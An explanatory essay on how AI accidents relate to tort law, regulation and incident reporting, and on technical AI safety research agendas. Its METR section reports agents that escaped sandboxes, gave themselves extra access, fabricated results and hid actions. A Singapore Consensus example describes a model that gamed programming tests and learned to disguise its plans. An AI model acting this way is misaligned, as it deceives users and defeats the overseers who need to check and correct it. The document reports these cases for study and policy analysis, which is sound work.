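# Technical AI safety research and the law on AI accidents

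## AI accidents and the law that deals with them

An AI accident occurs when an AI system causes harm that neither its designers nor its users intended. A standard example is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and hits another vehicle. Technical AI safety researchers study how such accidents happen and how to build systems that have fewer of them. Legal and policy researchers ask who should compensate the victim, which precautions a developer owes other people, and what it must disclose after an accident. Most of the law involved is much older than the technology. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the first major batch of American lawsuits over foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current chatbots and AI agents, came in the last few years.

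### Accidents and misuse

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives two slightly different definitions of accidents. The abstract defines them as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design of real-world AI ...". The body defines an accident as a situation in which a human designer had an objective or task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produced "harmful and unexpected results".

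The difference in wording hardly matters to an engineer, but it matters to a lawyer. "Poor design" suggests that somebody did the job badly, but even a very careful team can build a system that does something they didn't intend. "Unintended" also differs from "unexpected", because a developer may intend no harm and still expect some. A developer who foresaw the harm and went ahead will have a harder time in court than one who could not have anticipated it.

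Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with an AI system. Amodei and colleagues called it "abuse" and set it aside as a related problem. In a footnote, they distinguished it from security, which concerns attacks on somebody else's legitimate system, such as a criminal fooling a face recognition system. Their example of abuse was a criminal who trains a hacking system and uses it to break into a website.

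By 2019, people usually divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this division leaves too much out because it directs attention to the last step before the harm. Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The crash was an accident because nobody intended it, but a better vision system would not have prevented it.

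The word "accident" also causes confusion, because in everyday speech an accident is often nobody's fault. Commenters on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* argued over this. One reading places negligent harm somewhere between accident and misuse, but the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah's usage fits the technical definitions better, because they rule out a harmful purpose but leave open whether anybody was careless, and most of the law depends on that question.

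### A robot in a server room

Amodei and colleagues illustrated their agenda with a fictional robot that cleans offices. At one point they remark that such a robot had better not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it never means to use the water there. Suppose that it does carry the bucket in. The bucket tips over and the water ruins servers belonging to a company that rents the room. The designers wanted clean floors and rewarded the robot for clean floors, and nothing in the reward mentioned electronics. (Wrong objectives of this kind are one of several technical causes of accidents. Others lie in scarce human supervision and in conditions that the system did not meet in training.)

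The tenant will want to know who pays for the servers, which is a question of liability. A safety inspector, if there is one, will want to know what preventive regulation required of the robot's maker and the building's operator before they put it to work. The maker will have to find out whether incident reporting rules require it to tell anyone, since the same model is cleaning several hundred other buildings.

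The accident would be misuse if a dismissed employee had ordered the robot to empty its bucket over the servers. The tenant's loss would be the same, but the employee would be an obvious person to sue. The maker could still be liable under the doctrine discussed in the next pages.

### Liability

The relevant branch of law is tort. *Introduction to Tort Law* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) defines a tort as an act or omission that causes legally recognised harm to persons or property. The victim sues for it in a civil court. In common-law countries judges have made most of tort law case by case, so it covers new technology without a new statute. Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, and Lord Macmillan said in *Donoghue v. Stevenson*, as quoted in the UBC Wiki, that its categories "are never closed". According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is the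 only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today.

A claimant in negligence usually has to prove four things: duty, breach, causation and damage.

*Duty.* The defendant owed the claimant reasonable care. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) stress in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that this duty is wide for injury to people or property. A company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it, so the tenant need not have bought the robot to be owed this duty.

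*Breach* means that the defendant did not take that care. To decide this, courts consult precedent, expert opinion and industry practice. If the maker ignored a safety standard that its competitors follow, a court will treat that as strong evidence of carelessness. Following the standard helps the defence but does not rule out a breach. In the server room case, the parties would argue about ordinary questions, such as whether anybody tested the robot near electrical equipment and how much it would have cost to mark certain rooms as off limits.

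*Causation* has two parts, so some scholars count five elements instead of four. The claimant must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that it is close enough to the breach for the law to attribute it to the defendant. In an example from LibreTexts' *Negligence*, a driver hits a pedestrian, and a second driver, who has neglected his faulty brakes for years, then rams the ambulance carrying her to hospital. She dies of the second collision. She would not have been in the ambulance if the first driver had not hit her, but that does not settle whether he is liable for her death. AI supply chains often raise this difficulty, because one firm trains a model, another adapts it and a third puts it to use.

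*Damage.* Ruined servers plainly count as damage. If one of the tenant's customers had no equipment damaged but lost its website for a day, it has a much weaker case, because courts are less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic loss. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious gap for AI. If a developer's carelessness leads an AI sales agent to defraud a consumer, the consumer has no claim against the developer under existing negligence doctrine, because the developer had no duty to guard against that kind of loss.

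Negligence law can cover misuse of AI as well as accidents. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe three imaginary cases. In the first, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm during a test, and the worm escapes through a hole in the company's containment. In the second, a user tells a released model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. In the third, a criminal builds a worm with a model that its developer released without proper checks or safeguards. The third case is misuse, but the developer might plausibly be liable in all three. The modern tendency is to excuse the developer for a third party's misuse only if that misuse was unforeseeable. Courts apply this test unevenly, and American states have reached quite different results for gun manufacturers, so it is hard to predict how courts will treat AI developers.

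Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. The law professor Gabriel Weil gives the classic cases in *Your AI Breaks It?*: rubble from a dynamite blast hits a passer-by, or a neighbour's pet tiger bites off somebody's hand. Whoever set off the dynamite or kept the tiger pays, however careful they were. Courts reserve this rule for "abnormally dangerous" activities. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider how large the risk is, how much of it remains when people take care, how unusual the activity is and how much good it does. An office-cleaning robot would clearly not qualify. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development conceivably could, although courts rarely add new activities to this category and seldom apply the rule to a dangerous object once its maker has sold it.

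Products liability is a separate body of doctrine for manufacturers and sellers. Developments from the 1960s onwards made it substantially easier for injured people to recover damages, the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) notes, and from the 1980s many states enacted limits. The central American text was for a long time section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries courts often adopt. Under section 402A a seller of a defective and unreasonably dangerous product is liable even after taking "all possible care". The Restatement (Third) of 1998, which the textbook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, from CALI, reprints in part, distinguishes three kinds of defect:

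- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design. One robot leaves the factory with a cracked bucket clamp.
- A design defect exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe. Every robot of the model carries an open bucket, though a sealed tank was available.
- A warning defect exists when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk and their absence makes the product not reasonably safe. The manual never mentions server rooms.

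The difference between a faulty unit and a faulty design can decide a case. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), the owner of a nearly new pickup truck said that its rear axle assembly had come apart and made him crash. Ford said that the crash had broken the axle. A jury awarded the owner $215,380, but the Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial because nobody had asked the jury whether the truck deviated from Ford's specifications. The court reasoned that jurors might otherwise find against Ford over the design without proof of a safer alternative design, which a design claim requires.

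Only the rule on manufacturing defects is fully strict. The tests for design and warnings depend on what was foreseeable and reasonable, which brings them close to negligence, so van der Merwe and colleagues describe products liability as a mixture. Learned behaviour does not fit these categories well. An article listed on The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* page explains that the Restatement (Third) treats malfunctions as departures from the intended design, on the ground that nearly all malfunctions come from manufacturing defects. But a trained model can malfunction in every copy at once. The robot in the server room behaved as its makers had trained it to, although they did not want that behaviour. A claimant will probably have to argue that such behaviour is a design defect, and will then need an engineer who can describe a better design.

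In the United States, it is uncertain whether AI software is legally a product. Ramakrishnan writes that no state court has clearly decided whether software in general is a product or a service. In the case against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, a federal court in Florida held that the chatbot app could be a product for design-defect claims, according to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The parties have since agreed to settle. Courts more readily apply products liability to software inside a physical object, such as a robot. The question is largely settled in the European Union, where the new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to the law firm K&L Gates's *AI Product Liability* (2026).

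### Preventive regulation and incident reporting

Preventive regulation can penalize a company even if no one has been harmed, whereas a tort claim needs an injured person. A legislature or an agency sets safety requirements for a class of companies, officials check compliance, and a company that fails to comply can be fined. A stricter version is licensing, under which a company needs permission before it develops or releases certain systems. For the cleaning robot, a safety requirement might oblige the maker to test the machine around electrical equipment before selling it. The company owes this duty to the state, so a breach does not by itself entitle the tenant to compensation.

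California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to have safety frameworks describing how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. Neither law would ordinarily cover a firm that only makes cleaning robots.

Incident reporting rules require a company to tell a public authority about certain events after they happen, usually by a deadline. Both statutes impose this duty on frontier developers, and the EU AI Act imposes a similar duty on providers, broadly the firms that develop an AI system or market it under their own name. A report does not compensate anyone or establish fault, but it lets other people learn of a failure before it happens to them. Suppose the bucket tips over and the water stops a metre short of the servers. Nothing is damaged, so there is no negligence claim, but the operators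 of several hundred other buildings would want to know. Whether the maker must report such a near miss depends on how the statute defines an incident.

Safety statutes also affect liability claims in court. If a company broke a safety statute meant to protect people like the claimant, the court will often treat this as strong or even conclusive evidence that the company breached its duty of care. Compliance is weaker evidence in the company's favour. It protects the company from liability only if the legislature has created a safe harbour, a rule that protects a party once it meets stated conditions.

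Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort if they could have only one. One reason is that a company cannot pay more in damages than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent against the largest accidents. Another is that some harms, such as election interference, leave no one with an injury or property damage to sue over. Tort does have advantages, since courts can judge a new kind of failure on its facts while a regulator is still revising its rules, and courts are perhaps harder for an industry to capture.

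### The two groups of researchers

Technical safety researchers work in AI companies, universities and evaluation organisations, which test models for dangerous capabilities and unsafe behaviour. Some of the evaluators are public bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Policy-oriented risk researchers work in law schools, government and institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. The two groups overlap. In August 2023, more than 20 legal scholars, policy experts and AI safety specialists met at the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety* (Arbel, Copus and colleagues, 2024) lists the research questions that came out of the meeting.

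Lawyers mostly need evidence. To show breach, someone has to establish which failures engineers knew about at the time, which precautions they could have taken, and what those precautions would have cost. To show causation, someone has to trace a harm back through a model's behaviour to a decision its developer made. Judges and juries may not be able to do this unaided. They can call expert witnesses, but van der Merwe and colleagues point out that many of the field's leading researchers have close professional and social ties to the companies they would be testifying about.

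Technical researchers need companies to have a reason to use what they invent. Uber's car had an emergency brake, but engineers switched it off. Liability and regulation can make that choice more expensive. Reporting can show researchers outside a company how its deployed systems fail, which they otherwise struggle to learn. Legal scholars may also have useful ideas. Arbel and colleagues treat getting an AI system to pursue its designer's aims as a version of the principal-agent problem, in which one party acts on another's behalf but has interests of its own. They ask what engineers might learn from the study of incomplete contracts about objectives that leave something out, as the cleaning robot's did.

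## What the technical problem lists say about accidents

Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where the design went wrong. The designers may have given the system the wrong objective. They may have known the right objective but found it impractical to check often. Or they may have chosen the right objective but trained the system on too little data or the wrong data.

The five research problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) mostly concern reinforcement learning, in which a system (the "agent") tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. The paper focuses on problems that researchers could begin experimenting on at the time. It argues that accidents can be studied without discussing superintelligent machines, and that such discussion tends to become speculative and imprecise.

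### Wrong objectives

A negative side effect is damage to something the objective does not cover. Suppose a robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. If knocking the vase over saves a second, the robot will probably do it, because its reward is the same whether or not the vase survives. The designer could deduct points for a broken vase, but the room also contains walls, cables and electrical sockets, and nobody can list everything a robot might damage.

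Amodei and colleagues therefore discuss a general penalty for changing the environment. Call the state of the room at the start s_0 and its state after i steps s_i. A distance d(s_i, s_0) measures how far the two differ. The designer multiplies this distance by some weight λ and subtracts it from the reward for the task:

reward = task reward − λ · d(s_i, s_0)

Breaking the vase now costs the robot something, so it goes round.

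The 
penalty d(s_i, s_0) depends only on the state of the room, not on who changed it. Suppose a cleaning robot starts work in an empty office, and people later come in and put coffee cups on their desks. Each cup moves the office further from s_0 and reduces the robot's reward, just as a broken vase would. The robot can recover the reward by removing the cups, and it would do better still by keeping the door shut. The designer wanted a careful robot, but this penalty favours one that resists every change, including those that other people make and those that would happen anyway.

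A better penalty compares the room with what it would have been like if the robot had not interfered. Let π_null be a passive policy, for instance one under which the robot stands still and moves none of its motors. Let s_i^null be the state that the room would then have reached after i steps. The penalty becomes d(s_i, s_i^null). The coffee cups are on the desks in both states, so they add nothing to the distance. The vase is broken in only one of them, so the robot still pays for it. (The causation test in negligence rests on a similar comparison.)

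Using inaction as the baseline can cause harm, since a robot that suddenly stops moving while carrying a heavy box may drop it. Designers could instead start from a policy they know to be safe, if inefficient, and improve it cautiously. The choice of distance d also matters. A spinning fan counts as constant change if d compares camera images pixel by pixel, but as no change if d compares lists of objects.

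Neither penalty deals well with the bucket in the server room, since carrying a bucket through a door changes very little until the bucket tips over. For such cases, Amodei and colleagues considered penalising the robot's capacity to affect its surroundings. One existing measure of this capacity is empowerment, the maximum mutual information between the agent's possible actions and its future state, or roughly how many bits of control it has. But empowerment is a poor measure of potential harm. A button that cuts the electricity to a million homes gives only one bit of control, because the agent can either press it or not. An agent also scores high if somebody nearby writes down everything it does, although this harms nobody. And a robot that loses reward for being able to break a vase may break it straight away to remove the option.

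Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can switch off its camera, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make more messes. If designers notice that a robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, and reward it for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. The bleach example illustrates Goodhart's law: a measure that tracks success under ordinary conditions often stops doing so once somebody optimises for it. In a real case, engineers used a genetic algorithm to design a circuit that would keep time, and got a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby PC.

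The 2016 list contains ten partial defences. Capping the reward removes the incentive for some extreme schemes, but a robot can still reach the cap with its camera off. Several reward measures together are harder to cheat than one, unless the same trick works on all of them. Designers can also plant a "trip wire", a deliberate loophole that they monitor, and stop the agent if it uses it, but a capable enough agent might recognise the trap and do something less obvious.

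One might object that a bad objective only shows a bad designer. Amodei and colleagues answer that the same general causes, such as a system's incomplete view of its surroundings, produce bad objectives in very different fields, so research on those causes could help everybody. (If they are right, it also becomes harder for a developer to claim that nobody could have foreseen the failure.)

### Objectives that cost too much to check

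Scalable oversight is a problem when designers know what they want but cannot check for it often enough during training. The cleaning robot's true objective might be how pleased the user would be after inspecting the office for several hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so the robot has to learn from quicker checks, such as whether the user looks happy or whether any dirt is visible. Sweeping the dirt under a rug satisfies both. This problem makes side effects and reward hacking worse, because quick checks miss many cases that a thorough inspection would catch.

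To study this problem, Amodei and colleagues propose semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward for only a small fraction of its attempts while the researchers score it on all of them. In the simplest version, the agent sees the reward for a random 10% of attempts, and the researchers check whether it learns nearly as fast as an agent that sees every reward. To do well, the agent has to learn which easily checked signals predict the true reward, and when they stop predicting it. The cleaning robot might learn that asking "is the room clean?" is a good substitute for a full inspection. It also has to throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, even though it can ask people only occasionally whether they have lost anything.

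### Faulty learning

An agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results it cannot predict. The problem of safe exploration is how to do this without serious damage. A common method, epsilon-greedy exploration, picks a random action some of the time. In a video game this loses the agent a few points, but a robot helicopter that picks random actions may hit the ground, and a cleaning robot that experiments with mopping may put a wet mop into an electrical socket.

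Engineers often write an override by hand, for instance one that makes a helicopter climb whenever it gets too low. This works if only a few things can go wrong and the engineers know all of them beforehand, which is unlikely for a system that runs a power grid. Engineers can also let a system learn in simulation first, or let a drone experiment freely only when it is high enough for a person or a trusted program to rescue it.

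Distributional shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the conditions it meets in use. A cleaning robot trained on factory floors may use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash the office dog with soap. Systems often perform badly in unfamiliar conditions while still reporting high confidence. The false confidence can be more dangerous than the poor performance, because a doctor may not review a wrong diagnosis that a medical classifier reports with high confidence.

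Let x be the input (say, a camera image) and y the correct answer (say, whether to mop up what the image shows). Training examples come from a distribution p_0, and the examples the system handles in use come from a different distribution p*. Developers usually have many labelled pairs (x, y) from p_0 and few or none from p*. They want the system to perform well on p* most of the time and to recognise when it performs badly.

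One approach assumes covariate shift: p_0(y|x) = p*(y|x). In words, some inputs become more common and others rarer, but the relation between an input and its correct answer stays the same. If that holds, a developer can estimate the error rate in use without a single labelled example from there:

average error under p* = average under p_0 of (p*(x) / p_0(x)) × error(x, y)

The fraction is a weight that corrects for how often each input occurs. Suppose that 10% of the training images show carpet and 90% show concrete, and that in the new building the proportions are reversed. The developer then gives each carpet example a weight of nine and each concrete example a weight of one-ninth. The method becomes unreliable when the two distributions differ greatly. If server rooms make up one image in ten in use but only one in ten thousand in training, each server-room example gets a weight of 1,000,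 and the estimate depends heavily on a few images.

A more serious weakness is that the developer cannot test the assumption. The robot's camera supplies plenty of images x from the new building, so the developer can see whether carpet has become more common. But the images alone are compatible with any p*(y|x), so checking whether it differs from p_0(y|x) also requires the correct answers y from the new building, which the developer does not have.

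Suppose clear puddles on the factory floor were always water, which the robot should mop up, but the new building is a laboratory, where a puddle that looks the same may be acid. The formula applies the factory's answers to the laboratory's puddles and gives a low error rate. The robot has met thousands of such puddles, so its confidence is high. Nothing in its logs looks unusual, so the operators will probably learn of the mistake only after the acid has done some damage. Amodei and colleagues consider untestable assumptions particularly troubling for safety because they can lead to silent failures like this one. Paying people to label a sample of the laboratory's puddles would expose the error, but they would have to do this again in every new building, which brings back the problem of scalable oversight.

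Other assumptions are easier to check. A developer can assume that the mix of correct answers p(y) changes while p(x|y), the way each kind of case looks, stays the same. This assumption has consequences for the images alone, so the developer can find evidence against it without knowing the correct answers. However, the models it requires tend to do badly when they misdescribe the data. A more modest approach is to estimate how often the system is wrong in unfamiliar conditions, without trying to make it answer correctly. The system can then ask a human or fall back on a cautious policy, if there is time.

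### How later lists changed the scope

By 2021, large models had abilities that nobody had set out to give them. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues noted that GPT-3 learned to do arithmetic without explicit training in it. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, from the 2016 team, also worked on this second list, whose four headings are robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety.

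Distributional shift now comes under robustness, with an emphasis on very rare situations. For example, a self-driving car must obey a stop sign, but not one on somebody's shirt or one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Reward hacking and side effects come under alignment, under the names "proxy gaming" and "unintended consequences". An online platform that maximised clicks as a stand-in for enjoyment, for example, had the unintended consequence of getting many of its users addicted. Safe exploration no longer has a heading.

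Much of the new material in the 2021 list concerns attackers and features of a model that its developers do not know about. Robustness includes resistance to deliberate manipulation, and monitoring includes detecting malicious use and searching for hidden capabilities. The list therefore covers misuse as well as accidents, and some of the tools help with both. For example, a detector that flags unusual inputs can alert an operator to unfamiliar conditions or to a criminal trying something new. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also treats the 2021 list as the broader of the two. "Systemic safety" mostly means using machine learning to improve computer security and the decisions of institutions, which is narrower than the name suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues call policy and governance integral to safe deployment but leave that work to others.

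*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of an April conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. A planning committee that included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell wrote the first draft. The document groups research into risk assessment, development and control. It puts side effects and reward hacking under development, at the stage where designers specify what they want. One of its examples is a system that wrote "let's hack" and then passed programming tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to disguise them.

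Risk assessment has its own area, which it did not have in 2016. Part of that area covers the organisation around the model. If a company's testers find something worrying, the remaining risk depends partly on whether the company has a procedure for telling senior leadership. Research on AI policy is outside the document's scope.

An update followed a second meeting in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), with Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev as lead writers, adds a fourth area, societal resilience, on the grounds that growing numbers of incidents have shown that prevention alone is not enough. Some of the 2016 problems now have a record of real harm. A chatbot trained to say things that users approve of can end up pandering to their opinions, and the 2026 text links this behaviour to psychosis and suicide among users.

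Scalable oversight remains unsolved and has become more complicated, because companies increasingly use AI systems to supervise other AI systems and nobody has verified that the supervising systems are aligned. The 2026 Singapore Consensus narrows the scope in one respect. It covers general-purpose AI and explicitly excludes self-driving cars, so the most familiar kind of AI accident is no longer on the list.

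### What METR's 44 incidents show

A research agenda does not show how often each kind of failure happens. Some evidence comes from METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases in which an AI agent clearly acted against the user's intention. METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models. It collected the cases for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied their most capable internal models, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

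Eighteen of the incidents come from METR's own capability tests of models that companies had shared with it. METR found another 24 by searching public documents with the help of a language model. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards (the reports that accompany a new model) and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the remaining two with METR anonymously. METR believes most of the public cases happened in real use, and it left out tests that researchers had designed to provoke misbehaviour.

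The incidents include escapes from sandboxes (sealed-off test environments), agents that gave themselves extra access rights, and fabricated results. METR grades each one for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Twenty-five of the 44 incidents involve both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident, as long as it was in place.

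Much of this is familiar from the 2016 list. An agent that fabricates a result to pass a test is hacking its reward, and the user won't catch it if checking the result takes more time than they have. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its own tests to be cheating, and picked out only the most interesting. Reward hacking also played a part in the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. METR describes the agents in its catalogue as acting deliberately, but the incidents still count as accidents or near misses because the people who built and used the agents wanted something else.

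The sample cannot show how common such behaviour is. METR selected the cases in a quick, informal review. Almost half of the catalogue comes from Anthropic's system cards, perhaps only because Anthropic publishes more detail than its competitors. METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much worse incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 did part of the grading, although seven of the incidents come from that model's system card. The grades reflect how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent, not how much damage it did.

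METR looked for agents that knowingly exceeded their instructions, so its catalogue would not include a model that merely misread an unfamiliar situation. The catalogue is good evidence that reward hacking now occurs in the most capable systems, but it has almost no bearing on distributional shift.

### Real cases and the technical vocabulary

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) matched three of the five problems with real cases and asked what the technical descriptions had left out.

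Raji and Dobbe illustrate safe exploration with two fatal crashes, one involving an Uber car in 2018 and the other a Tesla Model S on Autopilot near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. Both companies used data from cars on public roads to improve their software, so other road users shared the risks of that learning. Journalists concentrated on technical faults, such as the Tesla's failure to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. Raji and Dobbe reply that the cars were in effect being tested in public, and that such faults are to be expected during testing. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated both crashes, paid more attention to the safeguards.

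Uber had put a human operator in the car, but the operator was looking at a phone. Its managers could check on operators' behaviour afterwards but rarely did, and the board blamed an inadequate safety culture. The Tesla driver could have overridden Autopilot, but relied on it too much and did not understand its limits. Tesla's system monitored contact with the steering wheel to keep the driver engaged, but the board found this ineffective.

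Raji and Dobbe's example of a side effect is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's recommendations that exposed subscribers' viewing records. Subscribers sued in *Doe v. Netflix*, and Netflix cancelled its recommendation contest. The subscribers had a good basis for a claim because American law protects video records unusually strongly, and Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have given way without that protection. In the technical account, a side effect is something that a well-meaning designer overlooked. In this case, the company stood to gain from the design, while its subscribers bore a risk that was not hard to foresee. Raji and Dobbe also include the harm done to people in building AI systems, such as the workers who are badly paid to label disturbing images.

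The third case is IBM Watson's Oncology Expert Advisor, in which the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston invested $62 million over five years. Because privacy law prevented the use of patient records, the system learned from treatment guidelines and journal articles instead. Its advice was often too general to be useful, and it adapted poorly to new evidence. When regulators approved a new cancer drug based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four patients were too few to change Watson's recommendations.

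The programme closed before any physician trusted the tool with real patients. Raji and Dobbe date the drug breakthrough to 2018 but cite a 2017 article for the closure, so the drug cannot be the reason the programme closed. They conclude that some tasks do not suit machine learning. IBM's genomics tool, which works with structured and consistently recorded data, did much better.

Some of these cases fit their problem loosely. Neither car was exploring in the technical sense of trying an uncertain action to learn from it, and the white truck case looks more like distributional shift. In the Netflix case, people released the data, and Amodei and colleagues had listed privacy as a separate subject. Watson apparently never treated a patient, so it is unclear whom it harmed.

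The two crashes are still enough to support the point. Each car had a human who could intervene, which an engineer would count as a safety mechanism, and that mechanism failed because of how companies and drivers behaved. A scheme for finding faults in the technical design will tend to miss such causes. Raji and Dobbe want researchers to derive safety problems from real deployments, to study mistakes in ordinary engineering work such as integration and maintenance, and to give people affected by a system a say in its safety requirements.

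### Harm from the surrounding structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's objection covers political conditions as well as commercial pressure of the kind that Uber's engineers felt. AI can make those conditions more dangerous without any accident. For example, if better data analysis lets a country locate its rival's nuclear missiles, both governments may feel more pressure to strike first in a crisis, even though the software works as its designers intended and nobody is misusing it.

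Matthijs Maas (2018) raised a related worry in *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'*, arguing that many uses of AI are prone to what the sociologist Charles Perrow called "normal accidents". Perrow studied the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and concluded that some systems make accidents practically inevitable, because their parts interact in ways that operators cannot foresee and a fault in one part spreads to others before anybody can step in. He also warned that an extra safety device is one more part that can interact with the rest. The Flash Crash of 2010, which Hendrycks and colleagues mention as an example of a rare event, seems to fit this pattern. Automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements and to one another, and a trillion dollars of stock value disappeared within minutes.

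Part of the disagreement with Zwetsloot and Dafoe is about words. The Uber crash was still an accident, so it shows that the technical lists leave out some causes, but not that the category is wrong. The nuclear missile example is harder to answer because no system in it misbehaves, so even a complete list of accident causes would not cover it.

The later lists pay some attention to competition. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how Boeing made unsafe design choices in the 737 MAX to keep pace with its competitors, after which two crashes killed 346 people. They treat the case as a reason for more technical research. If safe methods already exist and are cheap, companies have less reason to take shortcuts, and regulators can set stricter standards.

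That is plausible, but the 2026 Singapore Consensus is less hopeful. Its contributors say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that some prominent ones were of a kind researchers had known how to mitigate for years. They add that market incentives had not been enough to make companies use these methods. Technical researchers normally have reason to ask for more technical research, so this admission supports the structural critics fairly strongly.

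Critics of Perrow's theory point to "high reliability organisations", such as air traffic control and aircraft carrier crews, which run complicated and dangerous systems with few catastrophes. Hendrycks and colleagues think such organisations may one day operate AI systems, and they want to build detectors that would warn the operators of trouble. But the operators would still have to work out what is wrong, and the same researchers describe learned models as harder to understand than ordinary software, with errors that are difficult to locate and that no short patch will fix. If Maas is right, some accidents will happen however careful developers are. The 2026 Singapore Consensus cites Maas only in passing, where it discusses how well institutions recover from disruption.

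## How technical and policy researchers work together

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) listed "law and ethics research" alongside computer science among the short-term priorities for AI. The agenda came out of a 2015 conference, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting it.

Russell and colleagues raised practical legal questions about self-driving cars. If the cars halved the roughly 40,000 deaths a year on American roads, manufacturers might get 20,000 lawsuits rather than thanks for the lives saved. The researchers asked which legal framework would let the public have the safer cars, how a car should weigh a small chance of injuring somebody against near-certain damage to property, and whether a national standard should settle that trade-off. They also wanted criteria for comparing policies, such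 as whether anybody can verify compliance.

Their technical priorities show why that is hard. A proof that a system is safe shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. For the cleaning robot, φ might be that no room on its route contains exposed electronics, and ψ that it never damages electrical equipment. Even with a correct proof, the robot can still ruin the servers, because φ is false in that building. ψ can also be wrong, just as a reward can, and no proof can rule this out because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to compare ψ with. People have to decide which assumptions and requirements are acceptable, and courts and regulators routinely make such decisions.

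Russell and colleagues were pessimistic about giving the law itself to a machine. They thought nobody could write a whole body of law as a utility function (a formula that scores outcomes), even if the law were taken literally. A literal version would also work badly, because legislators write for people who interpret the law case by case and already share its background values.

The 2016 problem list was narrower. Its only line on policy, among the related problems, was about how to predict and respond to the economic and social consequences of machine learning. That line doesn't mention liability or regulation. The narrow scope was sensible for a technical agenda, but it left the legal questions for others to address.

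In March 2024, Arbel and colleagues, eight law professors and fellows, proposed "AI safety law" as a field of scholarship and set out an agenda for it. They defined safety broadly to include misuse, system failure, and systems that act on aims their designers did not want. They listed more than 60 questions, ten of them general and the rest sorted under eleven areas of law, from international law to tax.

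They also assured other lawyers that contributing doesn't require a background in mathematics or engineering. That is true of some questions, such as whether an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model would be a "taking", for which the US government must compensate the owner, or whether AI companies would break antitrust law by agreeing to pause development. Engineers have little to add to either. But lawyers cannot answer the following questions alone.

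| Question from the 2024 agenda | What technical researchers would have to supply |
|---|---|
| How can regulators audit systems that may be inscrutable and even deceitful? | Tests that still work when a model behaves differently under observation |
| Are some technical developments dangerous enough in themselves to ban? | Measurements of what a model can do, and forecasts for its successors |
| Should regulators focus on research, on AI laboratories or on particular uses? | Knowledge of when a danger first appears and who can still remove it |
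| How could a military AI system make the proportionality judgments that the law of war requires? | A way to get reliable judgments in conditions the system has not met before |
| Who is liable when an AI system with no human user causes harm? | A method for tracing the harm to a decision in training or deployment |

### Where the two groups meet

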